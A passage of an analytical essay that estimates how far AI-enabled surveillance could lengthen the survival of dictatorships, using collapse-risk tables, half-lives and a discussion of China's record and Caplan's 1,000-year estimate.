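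| What surveillance prevents | Yearly risk | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.7% | 18 years | 2% |
| A quarter of the falls caused by protest | 3.5% | 20 years | 3% |
| All falls caused by protest | 2.8% | 24 years | 6% |
| All falls caused by protest or elections | 2.0% | 34 years | 13% |
| All falls caused by protest, elections or coups | 1.7% | 41 years | 19% |

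The second row uses the estimate for local unrest in China from *AI-tocracy*. If face recognition reduced successful uprisings by the same amount, the half-life would grow by about a year. If the 1.3-percentage-point association that Frantz and colleagues found between regimes were entirely causal, the half-life would grow by about ten years.

A figure of 3 per cent is therefore easy to defend for a dictatorship with good surveillance, because the software would have to prevent only about a fifth of all collapses, which is most of those that protest causes. For a figure of 1 per cent, it would have to prevent nearly three-quarters of all collapses, and even the last row of the table is well below that.

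Showing that the annual risk of collapse is 1 per cent would require evidence from many regimes. If 20 heavily surveilled dictatorships all survived for 15 years, they would have ruled for a combined 300 years. At a risk of 3.7 per cent a year, about 11 collapses would be expected in that time, and even at 1 per cent the chance of seeing none would be only about one in 20. Researchers would also need to compare these regimes with dictatorships that were equally rich and well organised but had less surveillance, because oil wealth or a disciplined party could otherwise explain the result.

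China's record alone is not enough to establish how long control through AI surveillance could last. The Communist Party has ruled for 77 years, but for most of that time it had no AI. Even if regimes had a 3 per cent chance of losing power each year, about one in ten would last that long. People also pick China as the example partly because its government has survived.

All of this concerns decades, whereas Caplan's estimate covers 1,000 years. A regime with a 1 per cent risk of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting that long. To have an even chance, it would have to keep the yearly risk below 0.07 per cent through some 40 changes of ruler, if each governed for 25 years.
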